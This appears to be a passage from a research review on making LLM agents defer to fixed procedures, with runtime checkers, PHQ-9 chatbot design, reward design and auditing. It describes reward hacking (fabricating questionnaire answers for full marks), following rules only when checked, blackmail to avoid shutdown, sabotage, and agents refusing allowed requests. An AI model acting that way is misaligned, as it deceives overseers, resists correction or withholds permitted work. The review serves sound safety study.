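Software can also let the agent see the whole procedure and plan its own route, but block any action the rules forbid. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) translated procedures into rules that code can check against the log, such as "no refund before approval". Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software they built on. They used SOPBench (a different benchmark from SOP-Bench), with 40 tasks in each of seven areas of customer service, including both allowed and forbidden requests.

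| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Allowed requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| Code checks each call | 90% | 98% |

The written procedure made the agent safer mainly by making it refuse more requests. Longer procedures made this problem worse, and with ten or more rules in the prompt, the agent completed only 18% of the allowed requests. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden requests, while the code still blocked 98%. Whether the code blocks a call depends only on the call, so a clinic or company that switched models would keep the same protection.

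SOPBench suits this method because its procedures already come as explicit conditions on tool calls. Code can detect that an agent issued a refund too early, but can't easily judge how well the agent explained it.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, tried to cover the conversation as well. Before any customer arrives, GPT-5.4 turns the written policy into a graph, in which each point has a condition such as "the customer has agreed to the change". Each time the customer speaks, a second model, the verifier, starts from the last saved position in the graph and checks each condition against the conversation and the tool results. It stops at the first condition the agent hasn't met, and the agent then receives a message about what to do next.

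The researchers tested this on airline, retail and telecom tasks, running each task four times. They counted the tasks that GPT-5.4 got right every time, a demanding measure that suits a business handling the same request every day. The share rose from 19% to 61% on telecom tasks and from 46% to 62% on airline tasks, but hardly changed on retail tasks (60% to 61%). Telecom policy has by far the most steps that must happen in order, because the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and check whether it worked.

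Two of the researchers also listed the steps each telecom task required. With the verifier, 56.2% of runs had the right outcome and every required step in order, compared with 17.5% without it. An older system that checked only proposed changes to the customer's account reached 13.1%, because most of the missed steps come earlier in the conversation.

Putting the graph in the agent's own prompt wasn't enough. On 19 telecom tasks where the agent had to complete a permitted change, it succeeded in all four attempts on only one task, the same as without the graph. It also succeeded on one with a verifier that had the policy as plain text, but on 13 with a verifier that had the graph. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a clearer description of the procedure helps little on long tasks unless something outside the agent tracks its place in the procedure.

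PolicyGuide doesn't fully enforce the policy. It blocks an unauthorised change only once after each message from the customer, so an agent that ignores the correction and tries again will succeed. The verifier is a language model and can misjudge whether a condition is met. In an audit of 18 failed runs, the researchers traced ten to the verifier transferring the customer too early. The checks also cost about $0.40 per conversation.

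### The price of a controller

A controller enforces a procedure even when the procedure is bad. Schabert and Peters left out a fourteenth procedure, for inspecting packages in a warehouse, because one of its tools was faulty. The tool was supposed to report whether a barcode matched the order, but it reported a match whenever the order number was even, which contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. An agent that trusted the tool could get at most 59% right. DeepSeek got 45% right with step-by-step delivery. It did better with the whole procedure in its prompt (57%), because it ignored the tool and read the answer from the order data.

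Schabert and Peters treat this as a case where higher accuracy was misleading, because the agent hadn't followed the procedure. But in a real warehouse with a broken scanner, the agent that bypassed the scanner would have handled more packages correctly. It would also have hidden the fault, whereas the step records made the fault easy to find. It is better for the agent to follow the procedure and report that the scanner and the order data don't match.

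Software enforcement also protects only the steps that its designers thought to enforce. Yu and colleagues tested a customer service agent with software that submitted requests only after the customer had confirmed the details. With this software, GPT-5.4 passed on both outcome and process in 20.8% of runs, compared with 0.8% when it could submit requests itself. Almost all of that difference came from requirements about submission. When the researchers left those out of the scoring, the agent that could submit requests itself passed in 18.3% of runs. The software ensured that the customer confirmed the details, but it made no clear difference to whether the agent gave the required notices.

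In Schabert and Peters's trials, step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as the prompt and took longer by about the same factor, because the agent reread the growing conversation at each step. Storing the repeated text would remove much of that cost.

### Who chooses the words

Most of these systems control the model's actions but not its wording. That is reasonable for a refund, but a validated questionnaire needs its exact wording. The controller that Liu and colleagues built for medical forms, for example, let the model merge and rephrase the questions.

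Designers can have software deliver fixed text and let the model write only the replies. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (Sharma, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in use at a robotics summer camp with nine middle-school pupils. Software asked scripted questions about the pupils' goals and plans in a fixed order. The model judged whether each free answer was detailed and relevant enough, and wrote a follow-up question if it wasn't. Pupils gave richer answers about their goals and activities, but some follow-ups were repetitive or missed the point, and pupils lost interest. These problems arose in the part the model wrote, though a fixed script would have had no follow-ups.

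*Learning When to Ask* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for a humanoid robot that screens for depression. The robot asks the PHQ-8 questions word for word before any questions of its own, and a small language model converts each spoken answer to a score from 0 to 3. This keeps the wording fixed, but the model still has a large influence on the total score.

A looser design lets the model word each question and has code check the result. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) uses this design to ask people about symptoms when a wearable device predicts a migraine. Experts write a template for each question, and GPT-4 rewords it to suit the time of day and the conversation. Code then checks that the new version contains all the key symptoms and no banned phrases, such as "you have" or "definitely". If the new version fails, the user gets the template.

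Chakraborty's own example seems to fail this check. The template lists "blind spots, shimmering lights, or zigzag lines", but the reworded question replaces "shimmering lights", a term the article requires questions to keep, with "flickering lights". Even a working check would miss many changes. For example, "You haven't had any blind spots, shimmering lights or zigzag lines, have you?" contains every key term but invites the answer no. Only one person tried the system, for 60 days, and the article doesn't compare answers to the templates with answers to the reworded questions. For a validated scale, only the fallback has evidence behind it, so the clinic might as well use it every time.

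The designs differ mainly in what they leave to the model:

| Design | The model decides | Software decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Everything | Nothing | Whole procedure in the prompt |
| Step release | How to carry out the current step, and when it is finished | Which step comes next | Schabert and Peters |
| Run-time check | What to try, and how to say it | Whether a checked action goes ahead | Xiao and colleagues |
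| Locked text | What a reply means, and any follow-up | The wording and order of the main questions | Sharma and colleagues |
| Checked wording | How to phrase each question | Whether to use that phrasing or the template | Chakraborty |

A system can combine several of these enforcement methods, and the right choice depends on why the procedure is fixed. If a company only needs proof that an agent checked a sanctions list, step release or a run-time check is enough. If scores have to be comparable, everyone must get the same wording, and only locked text ensures that.

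### A PHQ-9 system

The chatbot in *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* relied heavily on instructions in its prompt. A stricter system could divide the work like this:

| Function | Who does it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and order | Code | Shows or plays the nine printed items and four options |
| Answers that name an option | Code | Records 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Any other reply | Model, then patient | The model labels the reply, and the patient chooses an option |
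| Requests for an explanation | Code | Gives a reply that the clinic prepared in advance |
| Total and severity band | Code | Adds the nine scores and looks up the band |
| Item 9, on self-harm | Code | Alerts a clinician to any score above 0 |
| Signs of danger in other replies | Model | Can raise an alarm but can't cancel one |
| Conversation after the last item | Model | Passes notes to the doctor and can't change a score |

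Suppose the patient answers the item on sleep with "I barely slept from Monday to Thursday." This doesn't match any of the four options, so the code sends it to the model. The model may choose only from a few labels, such as "partial answer", "question", "refusal" or "possible danger". It chooses "partial answer", so the code repeats the item's two-week period and the four options. The patient picks "several days", and the code records a 1.

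The patient should pick the option, even though it would feel more natural for the model to pick it and ask the patient to confirm. Barari and colleagues found that people tend to accept whatever a chatbot suggests. The conclusion of *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* is another reason to keep the model out of the scoring. If the patient makes every choice, replacing the model shouldn't shift the clinic's scores.

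If the patient mentions a divorce at item 6, the model cannot soften the question, because the code has already put the printed words on the screen. The model can save the remark and return to it after item 9.

The patient's nine scores are 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The code adds them to get 9, which is in the mild band and below the cut-off of 10. It also alerts a clinician, because the last score is above 0. The model isn't given these rules as instructions, so it can't weigh them against its impression of the patient.

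The model's remaining decisions can still cause harm. If it labels "I can't see the point of going on" as a partial answer, the patient gets the four options again instead of help. The clinic needs to test the model's labels on realistic replies, especially the rare dangerous ones. It can also set a low threshold for alarms, because a false alarm takes a clinician only a few minutes.

This system will also feel stiff. A patient who has just described a week of bad nights still gets the full sleep question, and a patient who doesn't understand "bothered" gets the same prepared reply as everyone else. If that reply is poor, the code will repeat it to thousands of people. But the clinic will have a record of how often patients asked about the word, which it can show to the questionnaire's developers.

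## How can a model be taught to defer?

Even a strict PHQ-9 system leaves the model to interpret unclear replies. Many clinics will never build such a system, and will instead paste the questionnaire into a prompt and rely on what the model learned in training. AI developers publish documents about how they want their models to treat such instructions, but getting the models to behave that way is harder.

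### What developers ask for

Suppose a clinic's prompt says, "Present the nine items exactly as printed, and do not explain them," but gives no reason. A patient reaches the eighth item, a long question about moving or speaking slowly or being unusually restless, and types, "I don't get this. Can you put it more simply?"

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a large part in training the company's Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, who wrote most of it, generally prefer developing a model's judgment to giving it strict rules. They think rules make most sense when errors are so serious that people need to predict and check what the model does, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate it.

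Rewording the eighth item doesn't clearly fit any of these. A misleading score for one patient is seldom a disaster, the model may be very good at plain English, and the patient isn't trying to manipulate anyone. The list leaves out comparability, which is one of the main reasons to keep a questionnaire's wording fixed.

Anthropic's guidance on *operators*, the businesses that build products on Claude, settles the case anyway. Claude should generally follow a restrictive or unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. In Anthropic's example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would follow the instruction. A legitimate reason for the clinic's instruction is just as easy to guess.

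If the operator and the user want different things, Claude should lean towards the operator, unless that would mean actively harming users, deceiving them against their interests or keeping them from urgent help. It should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with. So Claude should show the patient the printed item again, say that it can't change the wording, and perhaps suggest asking the clinic's staff.

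OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives the same answer more directly. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's introduction to an earlier edition, describes a "chain of command" that ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. The clinic is the developer here, so its instruction outranks the patient's request even if the model can't think of a reason for the instruction.

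Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Its overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control over AI, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). Microsoft isn't using the draft in training yet, but plans to use a revised version from 2027. The Chinese news report *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct* (Yang, 2026) says that the company's models must not widen their own tasks, and that business partners can configure the models within fixed safety limits. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that rule, if the patient still can't answer the eighth item, the model should leave it blank and tell the clinic. A nurse can complete an unfinished questionnaire, but can't easily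 tell that one of nine answers belongs to a different question.

All three companies would want the same response because the clinic stated its rule. If the prompt said only "Screen patients with the PHQ-9", the patient's request would be the only explicit instruction about wording. Anthropic would want Claude to consider what the operator would most plausibly want, but Claude can only do that if it knows why clinics use the printed items.

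In another of Anthropic's examples, an operator asks for replies only in formal English and a user writes in French. If the prompt gives no further clues, Claude might reply formally in both languages. That compromise is sensible in customer service, but with the PHQ-9 it could lead Claude to improvise a translation when professional ones exist. A clinic should therefore state its language rule in the prompt, preferably with the reason.

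Askell and colleagues justify their preference for judgment partly by comparing Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgment rather than follow rigid checklists. The comparison gives weaker support than it seems to, because experience made little difference to how well clinicians did against formulas in the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, and experienced surgeons do use checklists.

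Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. A model can fall short in at least two ways. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, explains that OpenAI distinguishes execution errors, in which a model understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out, from misaligned goals, which include misunderstanding what someone wants. A model that loses its place and skips the seventh item has made an execution error. One that softens the sixth item because it thinks the clinic mainly wants patients to feel comfortable has misunderstood the goal. Practice may be enough to fix the first mistake, but to fix the second, the model probably has to learn what the clinic is trying to do.

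### Examples of correct administration

The simplest method is to train the model on transcripts in which an interviewer gives the questionnaire correctly. Training adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to each word the interviewer said next. With enough transcripts, when an item is due, the model becomes far more likely to write it as printed than to write anything else.

Exact wording is hard to achieve with this method, because small error rates add up over words as they do over questions. A model that gets each word right 99.9% of the time will deliver nine 20-word items without any changes only 84% of the time.

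The training transcripts need to include patients who cry, answer "sometimes" or ask what a question means, and someone has to decide what the interviewer should say to them. If every patient answers readily, the model would probably have used the printed wording anyway, so it learns little about what to do when it would prefer different wording. If the transcripts come from human interviewers who reword questions, the model will learn to reword them too.

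Some transcripts should also show an interviewer making a mistake, noticing it and carrying on from the right place. If every interview in the collection is perfect, a model that accidentally repeats an item has no example of how to recover.

The published questionnaire systems provide little evidence of how much this would help. HopeBot and TRUST, for example, used general-purpose models steered with prompts and extra software.

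### A reward that code can check

In *reinforcement learning*, the model practises and receives a score, called a reward. In one common version, it gives the questionnaire to the same simulated patient several times, say eight, and a program scores each conversation. Training then makes the model's choices in above-average conversations more likely and those in below-average ones less likely. If all eight conversations get the same score, the model learns nothing from that patient.

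Questionnaires suit this method because ordinary code can check many of the requirements. For the PHQ-9, let

- *T* be the share of the nine items that appear with their exact text and four options,
- *O* be 1 if the items appear in the printed order, and 0 otherwise,
- *C* be the share of the nine items with one of the four permitted answers on record,
- *B* be 1 if the model branches correctly, and 0 otherwise.

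The only branch is the final question about difficulty, which the printed form asks only if the patient has marked at least one problem. A simple reward, with invented weights, is

*R* = 0.4*T* + 0.2*O* + 0.2*C* + 0.2*B*

Here is what six conversations would earn:

| What the model does | *T* | *O* | *C* | *B* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every item as printed and records the patient's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
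| Softens item 6 | 8/9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Says "Don't take this one too seriously", then reads item 6 as printed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sends all nine items at once and records "not at all" for each without waiting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Records that the patient refused to answer item 6 | 1 | 1 | 8/9 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Stops after item 4 to get help for a patient who has described a suicide plan | 4/9 | 1 | 4/9 | 0 | 0.47 |

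The model that stopped to get help receives the lowest reward, while a model that ignored the suicide plan and read out the remaining five items could get full marks.

The model that invented every answer also gets full marks, because the code checks only that the right text and nine permitted answers are there. It recorded no problems for the patient, so it handled the branch correctly by skipping the final question.

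Softening item 6 lowers the model's score by only 0.04 points. If the developer also rewards conversations that patients rate highly, a slightly better rating could easily outweigh that loss. Honestly recording that a patient refused to answer lowers the score by 0.02 points, so the model scores higher if it guesses an answer or presses the patient until they give one.

A developer can fix most of these faults. The program that plays the patient can set each answer in advance, so the code can compare the model's record with those answers. The code can also require a reply after every item and accept "refused" when the patient refuses. The developer can add a separate reward for stopping in conversations where the patient is in danger.

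The comment before item 6 is harder to deal with. The developer could penalise the model for writing anything except the printed items, but the model would then learn to go straight to the next item instead of telling a crying patient to take their time. If the code also counted every repeated item as an error, the model would learn not to repeat a question that the patient didn't hear. In both cases the model would become needlessly rigid, because the reward would penalise behaviour that wouldn't have harmed the score.

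One compromise is to let the model choose from a short list of approved remarks between items. Another is to let it write its own remarks and have a second model judge whether they are leading, but then the reward depends on that model's judgment. For a validated questionnaire, the list is probably better, even if the remarks sound a little stiff.

The developer also has to decide how closely the text must match. Ignoring differences in capitalization or apostrophe shape is safe, but using a general similarity score is riskier. The PHQ-9's opening question has 17 words, so a model that changes "2 weeks" to "few weeks" still gets 94% of them right, even though it has changed the recall period.

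A stricter reward would give 1 point for a perfect conversation and 0 for anything else, so a model that softened even one item would score 0. This can work for a short questionnaire, such as one with nine items. If a model has a 90% chance of delivering each item correctly, it gets all nine right 39% of the time. Eight attempts will then include at least one success and one failure about 98% of the time, which gives the model something to learn from. With 53 questions, it succeeds only 0.4% of the time, and 97% of the sets of eight attempts contain no success. A developer could start with partial credit on long forms and tighten the reward as the model improves.

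### Cases that look alike

A model trained only on fixed questionnaires may learn to repeat the printed text whenever anyone asks for simpler words. A developer can teach it when to follow the script by pairing cases in which the user says the same thing but the right response differs.

In each of these cases, someone says, "I don't get this. Can you put it more simply?"

| | Someone will compare the answers | Nobody will compare the answers |
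|---|---|---|
| **The prompt names the PHQ-9** | A clinic is screening patients: repeat the printed item | A student is reading about the questionnaire: explain the item |
| **The prompt names no questionnaire** | A company is repeating last year's staff survey: repeat the printed question | A nurse wants some background before a visit: use simpler words |

If the four cases are equally common, a model that always follows the script is right half the time, and so is one that always simplifies. Only a model that distinguishes the cases can do better. If 95% of the cases require the script, a model that always follows it is right 95% of the time and has little to gain by learning to distinguish them.

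The table has two rows because a model could otherwise learn the wrong difference. If every scripted case mentioned the PHQ-9 and no other case did, the model could score perfectly just by looking for the name. It might then refuse to explain the questionnaire to a student, or reword the company's survey. With all four cases, the model can't rely on the name. The developer should also leave some kinds of protocol, such as safety checklists, out of training and use them to test whether the model has learned the general distinction.

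The reward for explanations is harder to write than the reward for exact wording. Code can check that an item matches the printed text, but it can't easily tell whether an explanation for the student is clear and accurate. If the code checks only that the words have changed, the model can earn the reward by swapping a single word. A person or another model has to judge the explanations, so this half of the training will be less reliable.

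Training a model on equal numbers of cases that do and don't call for leaving a script can also make it leave too readily. In the example used for Heiner's condition, 2% of cases called for a departure, and acting on a clue such as hesitation would be right only 27% of the time. With balanced training data, it would be right 95% of the time, so the model would learn to rely on the clue far too much. The developer should therefore end training on a realistic mix of cases, or at least test the model on one.

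### Training on the reasons for a rule

A developer can teach the model why a rule exists instead of covering every situation with examples. Askell and colleagues think that judgment combined with a small set of well-understood rules tends to carry over to new situations better than unexplained constraints. They also believe that training a model on even quite narrow behaviour often affects its broader understanding of itself.

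In one example, a developer trains Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where doing so doesn't help the person. Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs, and apply that attitude elsewhere. A model that learns never to explain a question, without being told why, could similarly conclude that procedures matter more than patients, which would be a bad lesson to apply when talking with someone in danger.

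In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used older Claude models to test how far different kinds of training carry over. Anthropic had earlier published experiments in which models from several companies, faced with fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

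If the same pattern holds for questionnaires, a model trained on thousands of PHQ-9 transcripts could give the PHQ-9 perfectly and still reword an unfamiliar anxiety scale. The developer could add conversations in which the model advises a nurse who wants to soften a question, or a survey manager whose interviewers keep explaining a word. The model would explain how these changes affect the cut-off and comparisons with earlier scores. It would then learn why the wording should stay fixed in situations where it isn't giving the questionnaire itself.

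Questionnaires are very different from blackmail, though, because almost everyone recognises that blackmailing an engineer is wrong, while a model that softens a question for an upset patient is being kind. The harm comes later, when a doctor reads the score. Reasons may matter even more here, because the model can't see that harm during the conversation. But advice about ethical dilemmas may have worked because the model already knew that the behaviour was wrong, in which case the effect would be weaker for questionnaires.

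*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in advanced models acting as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. The models came from several developers, so these cases don't test any one training method. They show that a developer shouldn't assume a model is reliable just because it has stopped misbehaving in one well-known test.

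A model that has been taught the reason for a rule can argue that the reason doesn't apply. For example, a model giving a patient a questionnaire might decide that nobody will compare the score with an earlier one, so a gentler question would do no harm. Training should therefore also teach the model that, during the conversation, it usually doesn't know whether a doctor will compare the score with last month's or a researcher will add it to a study, so it doesn't know enough to decide that the wording doesn't matter.

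Askell and colleagues explain why Claude shouldn't undermine human oversight, but they also want it to refrain even when it is confident in an argument for doing so. A developer could do the same where less is at stake, by explaining why a questionnaire's wording matters while training the model not to reconsider the wording with each patient.

### Pleasing the grader

A model that uses the printed items in every training conversation may have learned to do what the clinic wants, or to do whatever the grading program rewards. Both earn full marks, so the reward doesn't favour one over the other. The difference appears only when the model thinks that the program rewards something other than what the clinic wants, or that no one is checking.

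*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) presents a way to measure reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker's behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change.

Changing only a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers could give a misleading result. If researchers convince a model that the grader prefers one style of computer code and the model starts using it, the model might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users prefer that style too. The researchers therefore trained models further on invented documents that presented as fact that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. The test itself then didn't have to mention the conflict, which matters because models may behave differently when they suspect a test.

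The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. Later versions sided with the grader more often, which shows that this tendency can grow during the kind of training a developer might use to teach deference. The run included no safety training, and the results come from one model, so they don't show how strongly released models tend to side with the grader.

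The risk is greater if the developer rewards deference only in some conversations and the model can tell which ones. Suppose the code checks 20% of training conversations and gives 1 point when all the items are as printed. In every conversation, checked or not, simulated patients also rate the model, and softer wording raises the rating by 0.1 points. The model could then behave in three ways:

| Wording the model uses | Average reward from wording |
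|---|---|
| Softer wording every time | 0.10 |
| Printed wording every time | 0.20 |
| Printed wording only when the code is checking | 0.28 |

If a model can tell which conversations are checked, training would favour following the script only in those. The model could recognise them by an accidental difference, such as simulated patients writing neater sentences. If the checks are random and the model can't predict them, it can't adopt that strategy. It then gets the most reward by using the printed wording every time, as long as the share of conversations checked, multiplied by the reward for using that wording in a checked conversation, exceeds the gain from softening it.

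Comparing text takes so little compute that a developer has little reason to check only 20% of conversations. Checking all of them removes anything the model could gain by behaving differently when unchecked. It also makes sense to exclude the wording of the items from the patients' ratings, so that the model doesn't earn points for something the clinic has forbidden. Neither step guarantees that the model will keep to the script in a real clinic, where it may infer that it is no longer being graded.

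Using a wider range of questionnaires doesn't solve this either, because pleasing the grader works on all of them. Training on the reasons for using the printed words might help, since it gives the model a motive that still applies when nobody is checking. But a model can also learn to give the right reasons because a grader rewards them.

Højmark and colleagues note that their method isn't limited to reward-seeking, so a developer could adapt it to questionnaires. One copy of the model would learn from invented documents that clinics want the printed items while graders reward friendly rewording. Another copy would learn that clinics want friendly rewording while graders reward the printed items. A model that defers to the clinic would use the printed items in the first copy and friendlier wording in the second. If both copies instead did what the graders wanted, the developer would know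 that the model defers to the clinic less than its perfect training score suggested.

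## How can deference be verified?

A clinic that buys a chatbot seldom knows much about how the developer trained it, so the clinic has to judge the chatbot by its behavior. It needs to know whether the chatbot gives the questionnaire as printed, whether the scores mean the same thing as those from the printed form, and whether both will still be true in a year. Even if a chatbot reads out every item perfectly, patients may answer differently than they would on paper.

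A model that reads out item 6 as printed may not be deferring, because it may have preferred those words anyway. The clinic can check by running the same simulated conversations with and without the instruction to use the printed text. Suppose the model softens item 6 for 70 of 100 upset patients and 3 of 100 calm ones without the instruction, and for 2 of 100 in each group with it. The model then gave up its own preference in about 68 of the conversations with upset patients. The conversations with calm patients provide almost no evidence of deference, because the model rarely softened the item even without the instruction.

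### Comparing the words

Code can check wording by *exact matching*. It ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, and searches each of the chatbot's turns for the printed item. A person then reviews any leftover text, such as "Don't take this one too seriously".

The same search can check coverage and order. If items one to nine appear in turns 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 15, 13, 17 and 19 respectively, the chatbot asked them all but asked the seventh before the sixth. As in training, the code should also check the replies and the recorded scores.

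Exact matching treats harmless and serious changes alike. *Edit distance* counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, but this count doesn't reliably show how serious a change is. Changing "hopeless" to "helpless" alters the item's meaning but takes only three edits, while adding a harmless "Next question: " takes 15.

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Timbrook and Eck (2019) tested edit distance and exact matching on telephone interviews, using experienced coders' judgments as the standard. The average edit distance was 1.7 for exact readings, 14.2 for minor changes and 37.6 for major ones, but no threshold separated the three cleanly. Exact matching agreed with the experienced coders 36% of the time on raw text and 75% on processed text about whether an interviewer had changed a question. Student coders agreed with them 88% of the time.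 A chatbot is easier to check than a human interviewer because its log already contains the exact text it produced.

Measuring meaning instead of words may not help. *Applying Machine Learning to the Evaluation of Interviewer Performance* (Sun and Yan, 2023) compared four automated measures on 34 mock recordings. The three word-based measures gave the highest average distances for major changes, lower ones for minor changes, and the lowest for exact readings. The meaning-based measure didn't distinguish the three groups. Newer measures of meaning are better, but "hopeless" and "helpless" would probably still look similar.

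### What survey researchers count

Survey organisations have long had people listen to interviews and classify what happened, a method called *behaviour coding*. *Methods of Behavior Coding of Survey Interviews* traces it to a 1968 scheme with twelve codes. Fowler's *Using Behavior Coding to Evaluate Survey Questions* describes a version in which coders mark whether the interviewer read each question exactly, made a minor or major change, or was interrupted. They also mark whether the respondent gave a usable answer, hedged, refused or asked for clarification. A clinic could use the respondent codes to find items that patients often struggle with.

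The method also provides a human baseline for judging chatbots. In *The Accuracy and Utility of Using Paradata to Detect Interviewer Question-Reading Deviations*, Kelley (2019) coded 10,345 question readings from 168 interviews in a household survey. Interviewers read 52.5% of the questions word for word, made minor changes to 34.5% and major changes to 13.0%. About 83% of the interviews contained at least one major change. The interviewers had been trained to read every question verbatim, and they knew which sections would be recorded.

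A chatbot that altered 2% of items would therefore do much better than these interviewers, if both counts used the same rules. Kelley counted a missing time reference as a minor change. That may be reasonable for "since we last interviewed you on January 22", but leaving "over the last 2 weeks" out of the PHQ-9 removes its recall period. A clinic needs to list which changes count as major for its own questionnaire before anyone starts coding.

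Kelley also tested a simple shortcut, which flagged a question if the interviewer read it faster than four words per second. It classified 87.2% of the questions correctly, but flagging nothing would have classified 87.0% correctly. It caught only 47% of the major changes. When departures are rare, a checker can have high overall accuracy and still miss many of them, so a developer should report how many departures it catches and how many of its alarms are false.

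### Checking an agent's log

Code can also check an agent's log of tool calls, as in Xiao and colleagues' system, but someone first has to turn the procedure into testable conditions, which is slow for a long manual. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automated most of that work.

In one of their tasks, an employee asks for a $2,150 laptop, delivered to a home address. The laptop is in stock. These are the relevant rules and the checks on the log:

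| Rule in the manual | Check |
|---|---|
| If the item is in stock, assign a warehouse picker | The agent assigned a picker for one of these laptops |
| Above $2,000, require a signature; for a home address, deliver in the evening | The agent set the delivery options with the right value and a home address |
| Place a purchase order only for items that are out of stock | The agent placed no purchase order |
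| Search for a refurbished unit only if the item is out of stock and slow to arrive | The agent made no such search |

The language model GPT-5.4 writes the task and the checks. Since it can make mistakes, it also uses the same part of the manual to write a separate *world model*, which describes what each tool requires and what it changes. For example, assigning a picker requires the item to be in stock. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, then looks for a sequence of tool calls that passes the checks but violates the world model. If it finds one, either the checks or the world model must be wrong, and a language model proposes a repair. The solver also looks for checks that reject sequences the world model allows.

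The wording of an order check determines whether an agent that does nothing can pass it. Such an agent passes "If the agent issues a refund, approval must come first" but fails "Approval and a refund must both occur, in that order." The system has separate operators for the two kinds of rule.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 tasks and kept 285, covering six domains. They inspected every task that passed the automatic validation and found none in which the model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the world model. They removed some checks that were too narrow. One, from a domain based on a video game, required a doctor to give a diabetic patient cookies, although another part of the manual listed other suitable foods.

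They then ran six small and mid-sized models five times on each task. None complied with the procedures at a very high rate. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a required call that the agent never made, 20% involved a forbidden call, and 2% involved only the sequence of calls. The missing calls were mostly lookups. In one task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order. The strongest model made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and did not change it. Two weaker models looked up the order and changed it immediately in all five attempts.

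Larger models probably skip fewer lookups, but any skipped lookup leaves a gap in the log. An agent's speech is harder to check. A cabin safety manual, for example, said that crew shouldn't tell passengers about a bomb threat. A check that banned all announcements would be too broad, and one that banned a particular sentence would miss paraphrases. For a patient questionnaire, a developer can partly avoid this problem by making "show item 6" a tool call that displays stored text, so that the log records which items the patient saw.

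### Protocols that fix the content

A therapist's manual usually prescribes what to cover but not the exact words, so matching text can't show whether a therapist followed it. Clinical researchers instead have experts rate sessions on a fidelity scale. Kuhlmeier (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, used this method on a chatbot built on GPT-4o for behavioural activation, which helps people with depression plan enjoyable or meaningful activities. The chatbot's prompt divided a session into seven phases, from a mood check to a closing summary.

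Ten psychotherapists and advanced trainees rated 48 chatbot sessions with simulated patients, scoring 14 components from 0 to 6. The average was 4.03, and 13 components passed the scale's threshold of 3 for satisfactory delivery. Mood assessment scored highest, at 5.42, and explaining positive reinforcement scored lowest, at 2.92. The raters also noticed that the chatbot seldom questioned a patient's plans. For instance, it accepted an evening nap as an activity without checking whether that was a good idea.

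The clinicians who read the sessions found that two had turned into loose question-and-answer exchanges, one of them because the patient kept asking "What if that doesn't help?" According to the study's completion check, the chatbot had completed all seven phases in every session, including these two. The chatbot itself wrote the markers that showed which phase it had reached, so they were no better evidence than a nurse's ticks on a surgical checklist.

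Expert ratings are noisy, though. An additional therapist rated 18 of the sessions, and the two sets of scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.80). By a standard formula, averaging four raters would raise a reliability of 0.55 to about 0.83. With one rater per session, a developer couldn't tell whether a slightly higher score came from a real improvement or a more generous rater.

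A language model would be a cheaper rater. *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (Cardozo, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with two trained human coders. All three used a 21-item checklist to mark which steps of a counselling protocol took place in two sessions, which gave 42 ratings each. The counsellors were human, and a chatbot played the adolescents.

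| Pair | Same rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two human coders | 79% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 and coder 2 | 86% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 and coder 1 | 69% | 0.26 |

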